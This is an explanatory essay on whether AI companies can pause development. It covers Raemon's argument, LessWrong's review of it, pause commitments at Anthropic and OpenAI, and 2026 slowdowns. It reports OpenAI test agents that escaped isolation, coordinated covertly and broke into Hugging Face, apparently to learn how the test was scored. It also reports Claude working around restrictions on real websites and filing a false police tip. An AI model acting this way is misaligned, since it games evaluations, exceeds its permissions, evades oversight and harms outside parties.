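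*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a problem that would affect even Raemon's ideal company. In its account of the plan, each generation of AI helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of how likely it is that the new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the researchers know they haven't found a way to align the next system, a company with the right culture can stop. But the assessment may be convincing and wrong, in which case the company would go ahead in good faith.

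They think this could happen even if none of the AI researchers were trying to deceive anyone. People can't reliably judge some of the most important work, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes the reviewers notice. AI researchers may also share blind spots because they have the same training. In an invented example, two tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they have exactly the same blind spot.

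Raemon's advice still has some use despite this argument, because a culture of looking for trouble would make people more likely to question such an assessment. But the argument does mean that the company needs to be not only willing to stop, but also able to stop when its evidence looks good and it has reason to distrust how it got that evidence.

Another reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Raemon's essay, arguing that because pausing is so hard, developers should aim to get alignment mostly right before they need a pause. This reader expected AI agents that follow instructions to be fairly easy to correct, so a company that took the risk even half seriously would probably succeed with its first aligned AGI. The reader still put humanity's overall chances of survival at only about even. If alignment is that easy, companies can manage with a much lower organisational standard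 than Raemon's, so the standard they need depends on how hard alignment is, a technical question he set aside.

### How LessWrong readers judged the post

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay (selected it for wider attention) 17 days after it appeared. The curator valued its simple but often overlooked point that changing an organisation's direction is harder than changing the minds of some or even all of its members, so one has to think about the system they form together.

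The essay was later included in the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on posts that are at least a year old. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needed two positive votes to advance past the first phase. Users then spent about four weeks writing and debating reviews, and a post needed at least one review to reach the final vote. Anyone could write a review, but only users with accounts created before 2023 could vote.

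Each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength *n* used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a vote of 1, for a good post, used 1 point, and a vote of 9, for “a crucial piece of intellectual progress”, used 45. A voter could therefore give the top mark to 11 posts. The organisers also gave more weight to votes from users with more karma, the score that users earn when others vote for their contributions. Most long-standing members' votes counted about eight or nine times as much as those of the lowest-ranked voters, and a few members' votes counted 14 times as much.

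According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted to fill 50 places in the Best of LessWrong. Raemon's essay came 32nd (it is number 31 in a list that starts at 0). First place went to a paper on AI control posted by Shlegeris, whose talk had prompted Raemon's essay. A post about the question of why people can't simply leave alignment research to an AI came 88th.

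One written review called Raemon's essay a helpful overview and asked for more research on how to design organisations. The reviewer thought the United States might come to see some AI systems as vital to national security, and could then start its own project modelled on the Manhattan Project or place officials with real power over decisions inside AI companies. Whoever took charge would probably have thought less about these questions than the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewer wanted to know which features of such a project would matter most, and what officials could learn from high-security laboratories, nuclear plants and earlier government attempts to set up new organisations.

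The result shows that the essay still seemed important to a fair number of experienced LessWrong users more than a year later, but it is poor evidence that Raemon was right about companies. Under the voting guide, voters rated how important a contribution was, and many of them already shared his worries about AI. People who have managed a large laboratory or halted a major project would be better judges of his claims, and the vote doesn't show how many of them took part. Raemon also belongs to the team that runs the site, and its moderators kept some editorial discretion over the final selection.

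### Raemon's return to the argument in 2025

Raemon applied his argument to a single company in March 2025, in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. After years of arguing with Anthropic's employees, he believed that its leaders were sincerely trying to do good by their own worldview, but thought they should be much more pessimistic about the organisational side.

Raemon's advice to stay small had not worked, at least in the sense that Anthropic had hired a lot of people. Two years earlier, after talking with its staff, he had believed that the company had some of the problems he feared. Since then he had been pleasantly surprised by signs that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, steered the company according to his own ideas. But Raemon called these impressions "vague vibes". He suspected that running a successful business took up most of Amodei's attention and left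 him too little to think about what aligning a superintelligence would require.

By this time Raemon was asking how long a company would be prepared to stop. He believed Anthropic was serious about possibly slowing down for 6 to 12 months. He wanted it to warn the public that AI developers might have to stop for more than a decade, because some of the necessary research might depend on a few people thinking deeply for many years. He also thought Anthropic's preference for quick experiments made it strongly averse to the careful philosophical work he had in mind. A company with that culture might spend a pause on the wrong research.

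Raemon argued that even a 15 per cent chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years would make Anthropic's strategy of racing look crazy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, agreed that 15 per cent would matter but put the chance at 2 to 5 per cent. The commenter who had estimated the value of a one-year pause also put it at about 5 per cent, but would not have changed course at 15 or even 50. That commenter thought it far more achievable to move a company from a token effort to one good year than to get it to stop for twenty.

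## What AI companies have done since when safety called for slowing down

By the end of November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly held back models or training runs for safety reasons. This is consistent with Raemon's argument, because he expected companies without the right culture to fail at some point but never said they couldn't slow down. A failure supports his argument only if the internal obstacles he described caused it, not if the company carried on simply because its rivals did.

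The public cases are also a biased sample, since companies rarely announce delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a delay while it happens, or to see a company quietly overrule a warning without consequences. The public record therefore can't show how often companies succeed or fail at stopping.

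### Promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, six months after Raemon's essay, nearly supplied the step he had found missing. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic said the system “implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models” if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. It could loosen the rules in response to competitors only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

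The October 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. But the central promise remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense “if competitors are blazing ahead”, and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

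Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two promises to delay. Both cover only “highly capable” models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts “until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead”.
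- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which even one rival is careless, which is probably when stopping would be hardest. Anthropic says of its stricter recommendations for the whole industry that “we cannot commit to following them unilaterally”. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that its promises don't cover, but this adds little because any company is free to pause.

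OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has changed in a similar direction. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would stop developing a model if its risk remained “critical” after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must still have safeguards in place while developing a model with critical capabilities, and must halt development until it has specified them. But OpenAI added that if a rival releases a high-risk system “without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements”. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

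Critics have doubted how much OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binds the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, says the framework is not much of a commitment because it includes too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

These revisions show that both companies are unwilling to promise a pause that doesn't depend on what rivals do, but not that they couldn't pause. Anthropic said in its policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The revisions only partly support Raemon's argument, because both companies point to competitors rather than their own problems.

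Anthropic's experience with its own rules is closer to what Raemon described. Its first policy required a full round of safety tests every three months. Staff largely kept to this schedule, but it partly defeated its purpose. Anthropic later found that the schedule had led teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods, and extended the interval to six months. In its 2024 review, Anthropic also admitted that one round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

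Anthropic has also struggled to say when a model is dangerous enough to trigger the rules. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Raemon claimed that noticing when to stop is itself difficult, and that looks right here, even for a company that has put a lot of work into defining that point.

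### The Superalignment team

One of Raemon's fears was that safety staff would set up a careful project while the rest of the company never accepted the plan. Four months after the post, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, who had co-written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

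The promise was smaller than it sounds, because the amount of computing power was fixed and didn't grow with the company. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would fall from 20 per cent of the total to 1.25 per cent after four years.

Even so, OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. “Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products”, he wrote. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team never came close to receiving its 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

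OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was moving the members into its other research groups to integrate safety work more deeply. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a longer response from himself and Altman, which said that delaying releases to meet their safety standard would be acceptable. John Schulman, another author of the 2022 plan, took over the alignment work. He left for Anthropic that August, as Leike had in May, but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support.

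The case shows that OpenAI was unwilling to give safety work the resources it had promised. Nobody has reported that the team asked for a halt and was refused, so the case doesn't test whether OpenAI could have stopped. It fits Raemon's fear of an isolated safety project quite well. The resignations fit less well, because Raemon worried about researchers leaving to escape a pause, whereas Leike left because he thought safety was losing out to other priorities.

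Anthropic, by contrast, moved staff into safety work in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it had reassigned dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This eases Raemon's worry about what staff would do during a slowdown. But the figures come from Amodei, and without the size of the teams they don't show what share of Anthropic's effort now goes to safety. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the same period, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

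### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident. One was Ryan Greenblatt, who had co-written the account of bootstrapping that Raemon recommended. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

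The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Some appeared weeks before the break-in. A high reliability organization would have treated these signs as near misses and investigated, but OpenAI seems to have carried on testing.

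This is the clearest public case of a company failing to stop in time, and it supports Raemon's claim that people miss subtle dangers or fail to act on them. It is weaker evidence for his explanation. Staff may have wanted to protect an important project, as he would expect, but they may also have had too many alerts to read, or nobody may have been responsible for putting the alerts together. The harm also happened during testing, before any decision about whether to release the model, so a company that asks Raemon's question only before each increase in power would have asked it too late.

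In early August, OpenAI paused some testing of an unreleased model called Astra, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On 18 August, it announced a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both Astra and the break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists a two-week pause in model testing and more use of AI systems to monitor agents. Some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold.

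ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would “act unilaterally in the meantime”. The pause counts against a strong version of the competition argument, because OpenAI slowed down while its rivals were free to continue, even though its framework let it adjust its requirements in response to them.

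The slowdown was therefore successful restraint, but it was partial and mostly came after the damage. OpenAI didn't tell Reuters when the slowdown began, so its full length is unclear. For Astra it can't have lasted much more than three months, because *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) was already comparing a new Anthropic model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Raemon had asked for an open-ended pause. It is also much easier for a company to persuade its staff to stop after a recent accident than after only a worrying test result.

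OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September and called for the whole industry to slow down. On the same day, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The call and the report are compatible, since the agents can also do safety research, but the report shows how quickly the work Pachocki wants to slow can now proceed without many people.

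### Anthropic's restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Amodei later wrote that Mythos Preview had “scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape”. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

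On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic noticed this danger before the public had access, and gave up about two months of general sales. This restraint succeeded, and it resembles the reduced release that a LessWrong commenter had described in chip design and self-driving cars. But it was much easier than the restraint Raemon had in mind, because researchers could keep working, selected customers could use the model, and nobody had to worry about losing their job.

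Anthropic was slower to notice a problem with its own tests. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, Claude submitted a false tip to a police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

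Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI, it failed to catch the problem in time but showed restraint after finding it. The suspension restricted how Anthropic tests its models but did not by itself stop it from training stronger ones.

Anthropic's largest announced delay came on 30 November. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers need to slow down at this stage. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan says it pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release and limits on employees' use of it. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can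 keep building the next model. Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic had earlier paused general releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models.

According to Nolan, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. If so, it is better evidence for Anthropic than the August slowdown is for OpenAI, because Anthropic acted on a risk before it had caused visible harm. Amodei said the delay could continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had only recently gone public, and its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. This is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, since they may have been responding to other news or may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

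The delay is successful restraint so far, but it is much shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Raemon believed Anthropic was seriously prepared to consider in 2025. Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

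Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even to its own disadvantage, but says it doesn't always do so. He thinks even its best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that by racing to build AI it encourages others to race. On that view, a six-week delay makes little difference to the overall risk, however well Anthropic carries it out.

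### Safety teams by 31 December

AI companies now face outside pressure over how they organise safety. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are carrying out voluntary commitments from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September.

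It is too early to count this as either restraint or a failure to stop, since the deadline hasn't passed and no team has yet had to oppose a launch. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies are supposed to have their teams and auditors in place a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. A company could meet the first deadline by giving existing staff a new title, which is the kind of goodharting Raemon expected.

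Some of this organisation existed before the government asked for it. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive unredacted risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, voluntary frameworks like this one later provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So regulation can't be the only reason companies create safety roles, although they may have created them partly because they expected regulation.

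Amodei wants Congress to go beyond voluntary commitments. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving a federal centre for AI standards the legal power to decide when a pause in training is warranted. A company would then have to stop even if its leaders had missed the danger or didn't want to act on it, provided the centre noticed the danger in time.
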